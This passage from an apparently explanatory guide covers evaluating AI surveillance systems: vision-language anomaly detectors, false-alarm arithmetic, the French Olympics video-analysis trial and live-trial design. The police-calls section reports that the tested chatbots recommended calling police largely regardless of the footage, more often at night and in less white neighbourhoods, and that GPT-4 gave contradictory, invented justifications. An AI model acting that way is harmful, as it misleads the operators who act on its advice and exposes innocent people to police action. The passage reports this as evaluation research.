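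A vendor can also make recall look better by leaving abstentions out of the calculation. Suppose the system detects 11 of the day's 20 fights, misses one and abstains on eight. Recall is 92% if the abstentions are left out and 55% if they are included. If reviewers recognise seven of those eight fights in time, the combined recall of the system and reviewers is 90%. A contract should specify this combined recall and how soon a review must happen to count.

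Whether a clip is worth a person's attention depends on how likely an attack is and how bad it would be to miss one. Suppose a look takes half a minute, sending a guard for nothing wastes 15 minutes, and the operator considers a missed attack as bad as wasting 1,000 minutes. Reviewers overlook one attack in ten. For a clip with a 1% chance of showing an attack, the expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost in minutes |
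|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| Send a guard at once | 0.99 × 15 = 14.9 |
| Abstain, and a person looks | 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.5 |
| Abstain, and nobody looks | 10 |

On these figures, having a reviewer look at the clip is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 1,800. The operator has to estimate this chance from the share of earlier abstentions that turned out to be attacks, because the classifier's own confidence is least reliable on the clips where the system abstains. If no reviewer is on duty overnight, the choice is between doing nothing and sending a guard, and sending a guard is better once the chance of an attack exceeds about 1.5%. The operator should set the rule for these hours before the first night shift.

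## Using a vision-language model instead of a fixed list of behaviours

A fight detector trained without any clips of hugs has little basis for telling a hug from a fight. Developers train vision-language models on very large collections of images, video and text, which almost certainly include many hugs and should also include pushchairs, buskers and people carrying mattresses. Some researchers therefore propose replacing the fixed list of behaviours with a vision-language model and a written description of what to look for.

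Using a vision-language model would spare operators much of the work of collecting footage. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection* (Zanella, Menapace and colleagues, 2024) points out that privacy concerns can make such footage hard to obtain. *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes how the knowledge already in these models can replace further training.

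An operator can also tell a vision-language model about the context. Noghre and colleagues give the example of punching, which signals violence unless it happens in a boxing gym. A classifier would need new labelled clips to learn that exception, whereas an operator could type it into the vision-language model's instructions in a minute.

### Matching a frame to written descriptions

The simpler form of the proposal uses a model such as CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length. Training brings the two lists closer together when a picture and a caption belong together. To classify a frame, the software measures its similarity s to each of the operator's descriptions, typically multiplies the similarities by about 100, and applies softmax:

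p_i = e^(100 s_i) / Σ e^(100 s_j)

Suppose a frame of the couple embracing has a similarity of 0.29 to "two people hugging", 0.27 to "two people fighting" and 0.22 to "a person walking". The formula gives the hug 88% and the fight 12%. If the operator hadn't thought of hugs and had written only the other two descriptions, the fight would get 99.3%. The formula has no option for "none of these", so the system still chooses from a closed list, now written as text. But this list is much easier to extend, because adding a description requires no training clips.

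Zanella and colleagues tested CLIP with two descriptions, one of a standard scene and one of a scene with suspicious or potentially criminal activities. Its ROC-AUC was 0.532 on UCF-Crime, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On XD-Violence, a collection of 4,754 videos from films, YouTube and other sources, it was 0.382, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that such models respond mostly to foreground objects rather than actions. The wording of the descriptions may also have lowered the scores, since photo captions rarely include phrases like "a standard scene". More concrete descriptions, like those in the hug example, might work better.

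### Asking for a description and a verdict

The other form uses a model that writes text. Zanella and colleagues built an early system of this kind, LAVAD, entirely from existing models.

A captioning model describes every 16th frame in a sentence. Some captions are garbled or wrong, so the software replaces each one with the caption from anywhere in the video that best matches the frame. A language model, which receives only the text, summarises the captions from a ten-second window. It is then instructed to rate the summary as a law enforcement agency would, from 0 for a standard scene to 1 for suspicious activities. Finally, the software scores the frame by averaging the scores of the ten summaries that best match the footage around it, giving the closest matches more weight.

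LAVAD reached a ROC-AUC of 0.803 on UCF-Crime without training on any of that dataset's videos. In the transfer test described earlier, a detector trained on ShanghaiTech scored only 0.561 on UCF-Crime. This is good evidence that broad training helps with unfamiliar footage, although Zanella and colleagues compared several settings on UCF-Crime, which may have raised LAVAD's score there. XD-Violence is the cleaner test, and LAVAD scored 0.854 on it.

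A live system would probably perform worse, because two of LAVAD's steps use the whole recording, including later footage. Without the step that replaces captions, LAVAD's ROC-AUC on UCF-Crime fell to 0.765, and without the final averaging it fell to 0.728. A live version could still search earlier footage, so it might keep part of the gain from these steps.

Ye, Liu and He (2024), in *VERA*, improved the questions given to a vision-language model without changing its weights. One copy of the model judged each whole training video as normal or abnormal, using eight frames and a set of guiding questions. A second copy received the frames, the verdicts and the correct labels, and rewrote the questions. After many rounds, they kept the five questions that gave the best accuracy on validation videos.

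| Method | Adapted to | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with two descriptions | Neither collection | 0.532 | 0.382 |
| LLaVA-1.5, asked directly for a score | Neither collection | 0.728 | 0.796 |
| LAVAD | Neither collection | 0.803 | 0.854 |
| VERA | The other collection | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| VERA | The same collection | 0.866 | 0.883 |

The fourth row is the relevant one for a buyer with a new site. On UCF-Crime, the questions learned from XD-Violence did slightly worse than the single handwritten question that training started from, which scored 0.811. The learned questions therefore seem to suit the collection they came from. One of the five questions for UCF-Crime is about unusual sounds, although the model receives only silent frames.

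VERA also multiplies its scores by a weight that is highest in the middle of each video and falls towards both ends. This raised its ROC-AUC by about 0.01, but the weighting doesn't suit a camera that records all day, because continuous footage has no defined middle.

The developers of the Holmes models trained the language model itself. *Networking Systems for Video Anomaly Detection*, a 2024 survey, describes the first model, Holmes-VAD, and the set of instructions and answers they built for it. In *Holmes-VAU*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a ROC-AUC of 0.890 for its successor on UCF-Crime. However, they trained it on that collection's own training videos, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a new site. The score also comes from a separate network that they trained on labelled frames. The language model then describes 16 frames, chosen mostly from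 moments that this network scored highly.

Researchers have continued to work on versions without such training. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Reasoning Framework for Holistic Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Analysis*, link three tasks in a chain: finding when something abnormal happens, finding where in the picture it is, and explaining it. *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) trains its model, but not on any of the anomaly collections. It reports frame-level scores of 85.3% on ShanghaiTech, 82.2% on UCF-Crime and 90.6% on XD-Violence. Weakly supervised detectors still beat it on UCF-Crime, which the paper attributes to the collection's low resolution. Low resolution would also be a problem at a station like Willesden Green, with its 20-year-old analogue cameras.

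The amount of computation these methods need also limits them. Holmes-VAU took 0.57 seconds to produce the first word of a description from 16 frames, and 1.4 seconds from 32. *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025) proposes calling the large model only for some frames and giving the rest the scores of similar frames stored in memory. This reduces computation, but one wrong score in memory could spread to every similar frame.

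### When to call the police

Anomaly scores leave the operator to decide what to do, but a generative model can also be asked to recommend a response. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?"

The study used 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York had shared online in 2019. Each showed one person. Paid annotators labelled what the person was doing, and in 39% of the videos it was a theft or a break-in. The models received up to ten frames per video and answered each question three times per video, for a total of 2,784 answers per model to each question. The percentages for GPT-4 exclude its refusals, including 2,246 on the police question.

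| Model | "Yes" to crime | "Yes" to police | "Yes" to police, no crime in video | "Yes" to police, crime in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 12% | 35–42%, depending on neighbourhood |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 39% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43% | 47% |

Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police 1,284 times. These answers can be consistent, because it can be sensible to call the police without being sure of a crime. The more serious problem is that the advice depended little on what the video showed. The paper's counts imply that 39% of the videos showed a crime, compared with 41% of those where Claude recommended calling the police and 49% of those where Gemini did.

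Jain and colleagues found that models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police when the footage was filmed at night, after allowing for the activity, the person's appearance and the neighbourhood. GPT-4 and Gemini also recommended it less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the questions didn't mention the neighbourhood. The person's skin tone had no consistent effect, so an auditor who tested only for that would have missed the difference between neighbourhoods.

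The developers have since replaced all three models, so these percentages don't describe current products. The annotators could also watch the whole video, while the models had only a few reduced frames. The design is still worth copying, because it compares a model's advice with what happened and with the model's own answer about what happened.

### A newer model misses most of the events

Members of the team behind the shoplifting study tested a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on surveillance footage in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026). They cut videos from ShanghaiTech and the higher-resolution CHAD dataset into clips of one to three seconds, then prompted the model to output 1 for an abnormal clip and 0 for a normal one. The model is lightweight and was already a generation behind the Gemini 3 models used to help write the prompts.

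When the prompt did not list anomalies, the model found fewer than 18% of the abnormal clips, whatever the wording or clip length. Its precision was often above 90% and sometimes 100%. One prompt with 100% precision found fewer than 1% of the abnormal clips, so a buyer shown only the precision might wrongly think the product excellent. Precision would be lower on a real camera, where abnormal events are rarer.

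Yao and colleagues then added each collection's list of anomalies, such as fighting and theft, to the prompts. The table shows recall on three-second clips for four of the 13 prompts.

| Author and length of prompt | ShanghaiTech, no list | ShanghaiTech, with list | CHAD, no list | CHAD, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.1% | 35.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, long | 2.9% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 13.2% |
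| ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, medium | 4.5% | 53.3% | 7.2% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, long | 1.4% | 43.1% | 1.5% | 30.6% |

The list usually helped a great deal, but supplying one defeats much of the purpose of replacing a fixed list with a vision-language model. Unlike the researchers, who knew which anomalies the test contained, an operator doesn't know what will happen on the platform next year.

*MoG-VLM* (2026) also builds a list into its instructions. One model describes each frame, and a second classifies the description as normal or anomalous using 11 indicators, including fighting, unattended bags, "inappropriate running" and trespassing in restricted areas. The description prompt avoids terms specific to any one dataset so that the same prompt can be used for streets, campuses and traffic cameras. But general instructions can't include details such as which areas of a particular station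 are restricted, or that passengers there run for trains. An operator who wants the system to use that context has to add it and test the result.

The low recall is consistent with the good ROC-AUCs of LAVAD and VERA. ROC-AUC measures how well scores rank frames, while Yao and colleagues made the model choose 0 or 1, which tests only one operating point. A model may rank clips fairly well and still answer 0 far too often. If the model gave a score instead, the operator could at least lower the threshold.

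Jain's models recommended calling the police too readily, while this one gave too few alerts. The footage and the questions were different, so the two studies don't show that newer models are more cautious. An operator has to measure both false alarms and missed events for the exact model and question in use.

### When a small change of wording changes the verdict

The two ChatGPT prompts in the table were supposed to mean the same thing and differ only in their level of detail. With the list added, the model found 53% of abnormal clips on ShanghaiTech using the medium prompt and 9% using the long one. On CHAD, it did slightly better with the long prompt. The best prompt for one collection may therefore not work on another.

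Ye, Liu and He give a smaller example with a different model. On UCF-Crime, the prompt "Describe the video and is there any anomaly?" gave a ROC-AUC of 0.531, and "Are there any abnormal events in the video?" gave 0.650. LAVAD's score varied less, from 0.793 to 0.803 across four versions of its instruction, perhaps because the language model rates a summary of ten seconds and the software then averages over similar moments.

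A question that works well with one model may work less well with another. When Ye and colleagues gave their usual model questions learned with a different model, its ROC-AUC on UCF-Crime fell from 0.866 to 0.814. The buyer's contract should therefore specify both the model version and the wording of the questions, and require a new test when either changes.

An auditor can check for this without labelling any footage. Suppose two equivalent wordings produce opposite verdicts on 30 of 200 clips. One verdict in each of those 30 pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 400 verdicts are errors, an average error rate of at least 7.5%. Agreement proves much less, because both wordings can lead to the same mistake.

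### Invented details and convincing explanations

Systems that pass a description to a language model depend on that description being accurate. In one video of a shooting, LAVAD's captioning model described a man walking in front of a car with a child in his arms. The frame did not show this, but the language model received only the caption and gave a low anomaly score. Replacing bad captions with better ones from the same video raised ROC-AUC from 0.765 to 0.803. This works only if another frame has a suitable caption, which is least likely for an event that lasts a second or two.

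A vision-language model can also invent details that make a harmless scene look dangerous. Jain and colleagues cite work by Fraser and Kiritchenko, who tested image captioning on artificial pictures of crime-related scenarios. The captions for Black men were more likely to mention violence and weapons that weren't there.

An explanation can be wrong even when it gets the visible details right. In one of Jain's videos, GPT-4's answer to the question about crime was no, because the person was simply standing near the door and reading some papers. Its answer to the question about the police was yes, because the person was "suspiciously lingering" and going through what looked like someone else's mail. The annotators had labelled the video as a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and a guard would normally see only one of them.

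Holmes-VAU produces its score and its explanation with different networks, so the explanation isn't the reason for the score. To create the explanations for its training, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model captions of each event together with the correct category, such as "Shooting", and then had people check the results. The language model could therefore write a plausible account of a shooting without working out that there was one. They evaluated Holmes-VAU's text by its overlap with reference texts. It did far better than general models, but some of that advantage may come from having learned the style of the references.

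*FineVAU* criticises both common ways of grading such explanations. It argues that word overlap fails to capture freely written answers, and that grading by another language model tends to reward good language over relevant facts. The paper instead proposes a benchmark built around the details of the event. An auditor can do something similar by splitting an explanation into separate claims and checking each against the clip. In the example above, the papers are visible, but the claim that they belong to somebody else is a guess.

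### Confidence expressed in words

A generative model can also output a confidence level, such as "95% sure", which it generates in the same way as the rest of its text. This number can differ from the probability that the network gave to its verdict, and both can differ from the share of verdicts that are right.

The surveillance experiments don't show how well the models' stated confidence is calibrated. Zanella and colleagues measured how well LAVAD's ratings from 0 to 1 rank frames, but not whether the ratings are accurate as probabilities. Yao and colleagues describe their model as highly confident, but its answers of 0 or 1 don't indicate how confident it is.

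Some developers ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. This can be misleading. In Jain and colleagues' study, Claude's three answers about whether to call the police differed for only 5% of videos, yet it recommended calling them in 43% of cases without a crime. The researchers had chosen settings that limit random variation, so the models were likely to repeat an answer whether it was right or wrong.

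A buyer can test the model's stated confidence on labelled clips from the site. If the model outputs "95% sure" for 200 clips and is right about 160 of them, the operator's screen should show 80% instead. That correction holds only for the same model, prompt wording and conditions.

### Is the mismatch smaller or only harder to find?

The main evidence for broad training comes from LAVAD and its successors, which do far better on datasets they weren't trained on than the earlier transfer tests would suggest. These systems should help most with ordinary behaviour missing from a small training set, such as hugs and dancing. They are less likely to help when the picture is blurred or when the classification depends on a local rule, such as which door drivers use, because general footage doesn't contain that information.

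A buyer often can't check what a vision-language model's training covered. The vendor of a purpose-built fight detector can list the training clips in the coverage table, but the companies behind many general models don't publish their training data, so that column stays empty. If the vendor rents the model from another company and receives only text, it also can't get most OOD scores.

The test results are also less reliable because companies have not disclosed what data they used to train the models. Some of the models may have been trained on the online videos and films in UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, or on articles about them. Nobody outside the companies can easily rule this out, so a good score might partly reflect that earlier exposure.

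Broad training probably reduces the number of unfamiliar scenes, but a buyer has to test the system to find the rest. The best test clips come from the site's own cameras and have never been online. They should include the harmless look-alikes from the coverage table, by day and by night, and the vendor should run them through both the general model and a conventional classifier. If the general model raises fewer false alarms on the hugs and detects as many of the staged fights, it is the better choice for that site, even though its training data is unknown.

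## Running a live trial and setting the alarm threshold

Test clips can show which of two models is better, but they contain far more fights than an ordinary week at a station, so they can't show how many alerts staff will receive or how few of those will involve a real attack. The operator has to run the software on live cameras to find that out.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

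Suppose 25,000 people pass through a station each day and an attack happens once every five days. The software detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the people who pass. On an average day, it sends 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 correct alerts and 0.001 × 25,000 = 25 false ones, so

precision = 0.18 / (0.18 + 25) = 0.7%

Staff would check about 140 alerts for each one that showed an attack. Detecting every attack would raise precision to only 0.8%. For a precision of 50%, false alarms would have to fall to 0.18 a day, or about seven for every million people.

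Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the share of attacks detected, limits how useful such software can be. With recall r, base rate b and false-alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In the station example, b is 0.2/25,000, or 8 in a million. When f is much larger than b, precision is roughly rb/f, which a buyer can calculate before meeting the vendor.

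The buyer also has to ask what the false-alarm rate is a percentage of. If 20 cameras each produce a clip every two seconds, the software classifies 864,000 clips a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per clip would then mean 864 false alarms a day instead of 25. The number of false alarms per camera per day is harder to misread.

Rare events also make recall hard to measure. If there is one attack every five days on average, a three-day trial has a 55% chance of including none. Measuring a recall of 90% to within about ten percentage points requires some 35 attacks, which would take about six months to occur.

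### The French trial around the 2024 Olympics

A French law of 19 May 2023 let police forces and transport operators use software to analyse live camera footage at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. It banned facial recognition and allowed the software to report only eight listed types of event, which did not include fights. The law also required an evaluation, which appeared in January 2025 as the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

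Between April and December 2024, four organisations used the software at 33 events, with up to about 800 cameras in some 70 places. The Paris police, the Paris metro operator RATP and the national railway SNCF used a product made by Wintics, and the city of Cannes used one made by Videtics. The total cost was about €0.9 million, according to *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a review for the Senate's law committee.

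During 20 days of the Olympics, RATP analysed up to 300 cameras at a time and received 2,085 alerts.

| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Overcrowding | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |

The 14 useful alerts match the number that RATP's operators passed to the security control room. They make up 0.7% of all alerts, which is by coincidence the same share as in the station example, but here most of the other alerts were correct. The Comité d'évaluation attributes the small number partly to the many security teams in the stations during the Games, who were already dealing with problems. More of these alerts might have been useful on an ordinary night with few staff.

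SNCF had similar trouble with abandoned objects. Of its 270 alerts for them at the Olympics, 168 were false. The software classified station furniture as luggage in 94 cases, and reflections, puddles or patches of light as luggage in 35. Another 81 alerts correctly detected cleaning equipment that nobody needed to check. SNCF considered only the remaining 21 relevant.

Over 56 days of live use, SNCF received 1,552 alerts. Of the alerts for entry into a closed area, 660 were correct and 233 were false. About two thirds of the alerts for abandoned objects were false. The committee also writes that over 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts at the Olympics were correct. If the 56 days include the Games, these figures conflict, because an 80% rate would require at least 685 correct closed-area alerts at the Olympics, more than the 660 in the whole period. An auditor given a summary percentage like this should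 ask for the underlying log.

The Paris police kept no such statistics during the Olympics. At the Paralympics, they recorded 401 alerts for overcrowding, of which 42 were false, and 21 for movement in the wrong direction, all correct. They also recorded seven fire alerts, three of them false, and two correct alerts for sudden crowd movements. Of these 431 alerts, 55 led the command room to act.

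Cannes had by far the most alarms. During the 13 days of its film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras raised 37,194 alarms, an average of one every 30 seconds. One municipal police officer at a time was on duty to handle them. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

Cannes received nearly 500 times as many alerts per camera per day as RATP. They used different software, which may explain part of the gap. But RATP had spent ten days adjusting its system before the Olympics, while Cannes had only four days before the festival. RATP's cameras are also mounted about 2.5 metres high in enclosed stations, where the committee found that the software generally worked better than outdoors.

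The software did worst at detecting people who had fallen. In Paris, it confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size, and the police dropped this function before live use. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person. Both products also mistook headlights, illuminated signs and low sun on fountains for fires. The committee was generally satisfied with the detection of people in closed areas, people going the wrong way and overcrowding, all of which depend on where people are or how they move. It found the results for sudden crowd movements uncertain.

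### Two kinds of false alarm

The Comité d'évaluation calls an alert a technical false positive when the software is wrong about what the camera shows, such as when it reports a puddle as a suitcase. An alert is an operational false positive when the software is right but nobody needs to act, such as when it reports a person in a closed area and that person is a maintenance worker on the tracks. At Willesden Green, staff could mark a similar alert as valid with no action required.

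Some cases don't clearly fit either description. A suitcase may stand alone in the picture for a minute while its owner waits just outside the frame. The committee suggests that an alert is acceptable here because someone can check another camera. SNCF wrote its own rule for objects, which treated a suitcase, opaque bin bag or gas cylinder as worth checking, and a bucket or broom as irrelevant because neither could hide anything.

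Someone has to write down before the trial which alerts count as correct, because the same alerts can otherwise support very different claims. SNCF's precision for abandoned objects was 38% if cleaning equipment counts as correct and 8% if it doesn't. RATP's precision for people in closed areas was 79% by the technical measure and 0.7% by the operational one. For the operational figures, RATP counted alerts that it passed to the control room, while SNCF counted objects worth checking, so comparing those figures doesn't show which system performed better.

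The two kinds of error also need different remedies. More varied training footage or a better camera position may stop the software from mistaking puddles for luggage, but the software can't learn from footage which workers have permission to be on the tracks on a given night. To prevent alerts about authorised workers, the operator needs a maintenance schedule, a smaller detection zone or a way to pause the alerts from one camera. French staff couldn't pause them without the system's administrators.

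### What changed between the setup and the Games

To configure a site, operators draw the detection zones on each camera's picture and choose the thresholds. Before the Olympics, they did this in fine weather. Heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, and they had to switch some cameras off for a time. At the Gare du Nord in Paris, SNCF had added furniture since the configuration, and the software reported the furniture and puddles as abandoned luggage.

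Rain is a case of covariate shift. The furniture is a different problem because the software had to recognise a harmless object that wasn't there during setup. The alerts became unreliable without much change to the station or the software.

The Comité d'évaluation found that darkness also made detection markedly worse, even with infrared cameras. Cameras farther from the people in view produced more false alarms. High cameras are safer from vandals and thieves, but they show people smaller and from an unfamiliar angle. Some temporary cameras sent their footage over the mobile network, which could not always carry enough frames per second for the software to work properly.

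Other errors came from geometry. In a platform camera's flat image, the head and chest of someone standing safely on the platform can overlap the tracks, so the software reports a person on the tracks. SNCF's software also had trouble finding the outline of a train, so it reported passengers getting on and off. If someone knocks a camera, the drawn zone no longer covers the right part of the scene, which causes false alarms and missed events.

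At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, branches in the wind, animals and insects set off false alerts for people in a closed area. The site was still one of the most useful, because the police were watching an uninhabited island too large to patrol constantly, and officers on bicycles could reach it fairly quickly after an alert. The committee saw much less use for a camera aimed at a side entrance where police already stood.

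### What Cannes did better the second time

Cannes tried the software again in late 2024 at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. Preparation began earlier this time, and a national police officer who knew the area took part in the trial. The city chose fixed cameras that had a suitable resolution and were not too high. Videtics adjusted the settings, and the police raised the alarm threshold.

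Managers and officers told the Comité d'évaluation that false alarms had become much less of a burden. The weapon detector had also improved. At the festival, it had reacted to outstretched arms and to someone scratching their nose, but missed some police officers' guns. At the Christmas market, it detected soldiers' rifles, but also toy pistols. Its only alert that sent officers to the scene was for a blunt katana won at the funfair. It still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

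Much of the improvement must have come from the cameras, settings and staff, since the software did not learn from the footage it analysed. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of alerts even if nothing else had changed. It can also lower recall, so fewer alerts alone do not show that detection improved. The Christmas market was long enough for Videtics to correct its settings during the event. At the marathon, the software had the permitted direction of movement reversed, and the company fixed the error only after the race.

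### Why the trial hardly measured missed events

To count missed events, someone has to find them without relying on the software's alerts. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for people to review a sample of the footage, but only some operators did so, and only occasionally. They cited a lack of time and staff. The committee also wanted employees to leave bags or enter closed areas on purpose, to test whether the software detected these events.

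SNCF compared the alerts with its control-room log and found no recorded incident that the software should have detected but missed. The log covered only incidents that staff had noticed. When dangerous crowding occurred at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to detect it had a suitable view, so the incident provided no evidence about the software's recall.

On the day of the committee's visit to Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols, but nobody had checked whether it had missed any others. After the committee asked, the police confirmed that there had been only two. The check took little effort, so lack of time is a weak reason for skipping such checks at closed sites. A sudden crowd movement, however, is much harder to stage.

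A low number of false alarms can be misleading if recall isn't measured. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no alerts for them during the Olympics. At the Cannes festival, an overcrowding alert required more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and the system issued none. These settings may have been sensible, but we can't tell from the lack of alerts.

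The software led to few interventions. Dumont and de La Gontrie count one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, mostly for people in closed areas. RATP also sent staff out in a few cases and said it had halved its response time to alerts. All four organisations wanted to keep or extend the system. The senators concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making it permanent or abandoning it.

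That seems right for the system as a whole, but the evidence is more decisive for some functions than for others. An operator with a closed area that few people enter has good reason to try an intrusion detector. The results for detecting fallen people were bad enough to justify no longer using these versions for that purpose. The trial provides no direct evidence about fight detection.

### French law and the German systems

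The trial ended on 31 March 2025. In *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux*, Riotton (2025) told the National Assembly that a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics proposed resuming the trial until 31 December 2027. She listed further reviews of security at the Paris Games, including one by the national audit court, and wrote that all of them found the trial's conditions unsuitable for judging the technology's usefulness.

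Parliament then debated a longer extension in the RIPOST security bill. An Assembly committee deleted the extension in June 2026 by adopting *Amendement n°CL318*, from Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), which referred to the evaluation. Other members proposed restoring it with an end date of 31 December 2030, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. The Senate passed the final bill on 21 July, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026).

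Clubic (2026) reports that the resulting law of 18 August 2026 extends the experiment to the end of 2030. It also allows the software in particularly exposed buildings and public places, not just at events, but still does not cover political demonstrations. The Constitutional Council limited each authorisation for permanently threatened sites to three months, though the authorities can renew it. In early October, lawyers were still waiting for the interior minister's list of sites.

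Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reports that the transport minister has named the Gare du Nord, Marseille's main station and airports as possible sites. SNCF therefore has good reason to repeat its test of abandoned-object detection at the Gare du Nord in the rain before it relies on the alerts.

Buyers of fight detectors need results from systems designed to detect fights, such as those in Mannheim and Hamburg. They should ask the police there for the number of alerts per camera per day, the share of alerts that showed a listed behaviour, and the number of recorded fights that raised no alert. Mannheim's 2,000 staged fights could also help measure recall, provided the police kept some out of the training footage. Hamburg's police also use their system to detect people lying down, which the French products did badly. Hamburg's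 software is different and may do better, but this function needs a separate test.

If the 25% error rate in Berlin's tender means a precision of 75%, the station in the earlier example could have at most 0.06 false alarms a day, or 2.4 per million people. A contract with this requirement should also specify how long the trial must run to show that the system meets it.

### Silent running and staged events

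In silent running, the software analyses live footage and stores its alerts without sending them to the staff on duty, who work as usual. Reviewers go through the alerts the next day. For each one, they record whether the defined event happened, whether anyone would have needed to act, and the weather, light and crowding. They count several alerts about the same maintenance crew as one event, but also record the total number of alerts, because each one would interrupt someone.

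The length of this phase depends on what the operator wants to show. Suppose the target is fewer than seven false alarms per million people. Even if the software raises none, about 430,000 people must pass before the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below the target. At 25,000 a day, that takes 17 days. If the software raises ten false alarms in that time, the long-run average per 17 days could be from about 5 to 18.

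Silent running will probably include too few attacks to measure recall, so the operator has to stage some. Actors who aren't in the training clips can perform fights under each kind of camera, by day and night, in wet and dry weather. Some fights should be short or half hidden by a pillar. The same actors should also hug, play-fight and help each other up, since a detector that reacts to any two people touching would otherwise get a perfect score.

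If the software detects 54 of 60 staged fights, recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. With only ten fights per camera, nine detections also give 90%, but that result is consistent with a true recall as low as 56%. The operator can combine results from cameras with similar height, lighting and crowding, but should keep a dark platform separate from a bright ticket hall. Staged fights probably overstate recall on real ones, as the shoplifting study's lower score on real thefts suggests.

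### Searching for events the software missed

Reviewing random hours of footage works for measuring recall on common events. For example, suppose reviewers who don't know what the software reported find 50 people entering a closed area. If the software sent an alert for 40 of them, its recall in that sample is 80%.

Reviewing a random sample of footage is not a workable way to estimate recall for rare attacks. With 20 cameras recording around the clock and one attack every five days, filmed by a single camera, there is one attack in 2,400 hours of footage. A reviewer who watched 100 random hours would find 0.04 attacks on average, and would learn almost nothing about recall from finding none.

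The operator can instead start with records that don't depend on the software, such as police reports, emergency calls and staff logs. If these list 40 attacks that happened on camera in a year and the software sent an alert for 30 of them, recall on reported attacks is 75%. Attacks that nobody reported may be harder to detect, so the true figure could be lower. Someone has to save the footage of each reported attack before the system deletes it. RATP normally keeps most of its footage for only three days.

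Clips that score just below the alarm threshold are also worth checking for missed events. Suppose the threshold for abandoned bags is 0.8, and 2,000 clips in a month score between 0.6 and 0.8. Reviewers watch a random 200 of them and find three abandoned bags. Since they watched a tenth of the clips, the estimate is 30 missed bags in that range. With only three finds, the true number could be from about 6 to 88. This check can't find a bag that the software scored at 0.1, so it has to supplement the random review rather than replace it.

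### A threshold for each camera

With results from silent running and staged events, the operator can compare thresholds for each camera. The following numbers are invented.

| Camera | Threshold | False alarms a day | Staged fights detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket hall | 0.6 | 3 | 28 of 30 |
| Ticket hall | 0.8 | 1 | 22 of 30 |
| Platform 1 | 0.6 | 31 | 27 of 30 |
| Platform 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 17 of 30 |

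Suppose the operator can accept five false alarms per camera per day and wants the software to detect at least 25 of the 30 fights at each camera. A threshold of 0.6 works in the ticket hall. On platform 1, the software raises too many false alarms at 0.6 and misses too many fights at 0.8. If the thresholds in between also fail, the operator has to improve the platform 1 camera or leave the fight detector off there. Using 0.8 for both cameras would keep false alarms low, but the software would detect only 39 of the 60 fights.

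The operator could still decide that the extra checking on platform 1 is worthwhile. Lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 26 false alarms a day and detects an additional third of all fights. If a real fight happens there every 20 days, the lower threshold catches one more fight every 60 days and adds 1,560 false alarms over that time. At half a minute each, that is 13 hours of checking per additional fight. Cannes chose lower cameras, and moving this one lower may cost less than the extra checking.

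The operator should choose thresholds on one part of the trial footage and test them on a later part, because if it tries enough thresholds, one will look good by luck on the clips used to choose it. The vendor must not change the settings during the second part. If the vendor installs new software or redraws a zone, that part starts again.

### Repeating the trial and deciding when to stop

A trial in June cannot show how the software handles snow, winter coats or a platform that is dark by five o'clock. The operator can repeat silent running and the staged events for two or three weeks in each season, and report each season separately, because a yearly average could hide failure throughout the winter. The three-month limit on some French authorisations fits this plan, since each renewal could depend on results from the season just ended.

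Changes such as new lamps, building work, a market stall or a software update call for a new test straight away. A moved camera is easier to catch, because someone can compare its picture with a reference image each morning and check that the drawn zones still line up with the platform edge. Before an event, the organisers should tell the operator where they will put barriers and tents. At the music awards in Cannes, poor coordination with the organisers left some detection zones in the wrong places.

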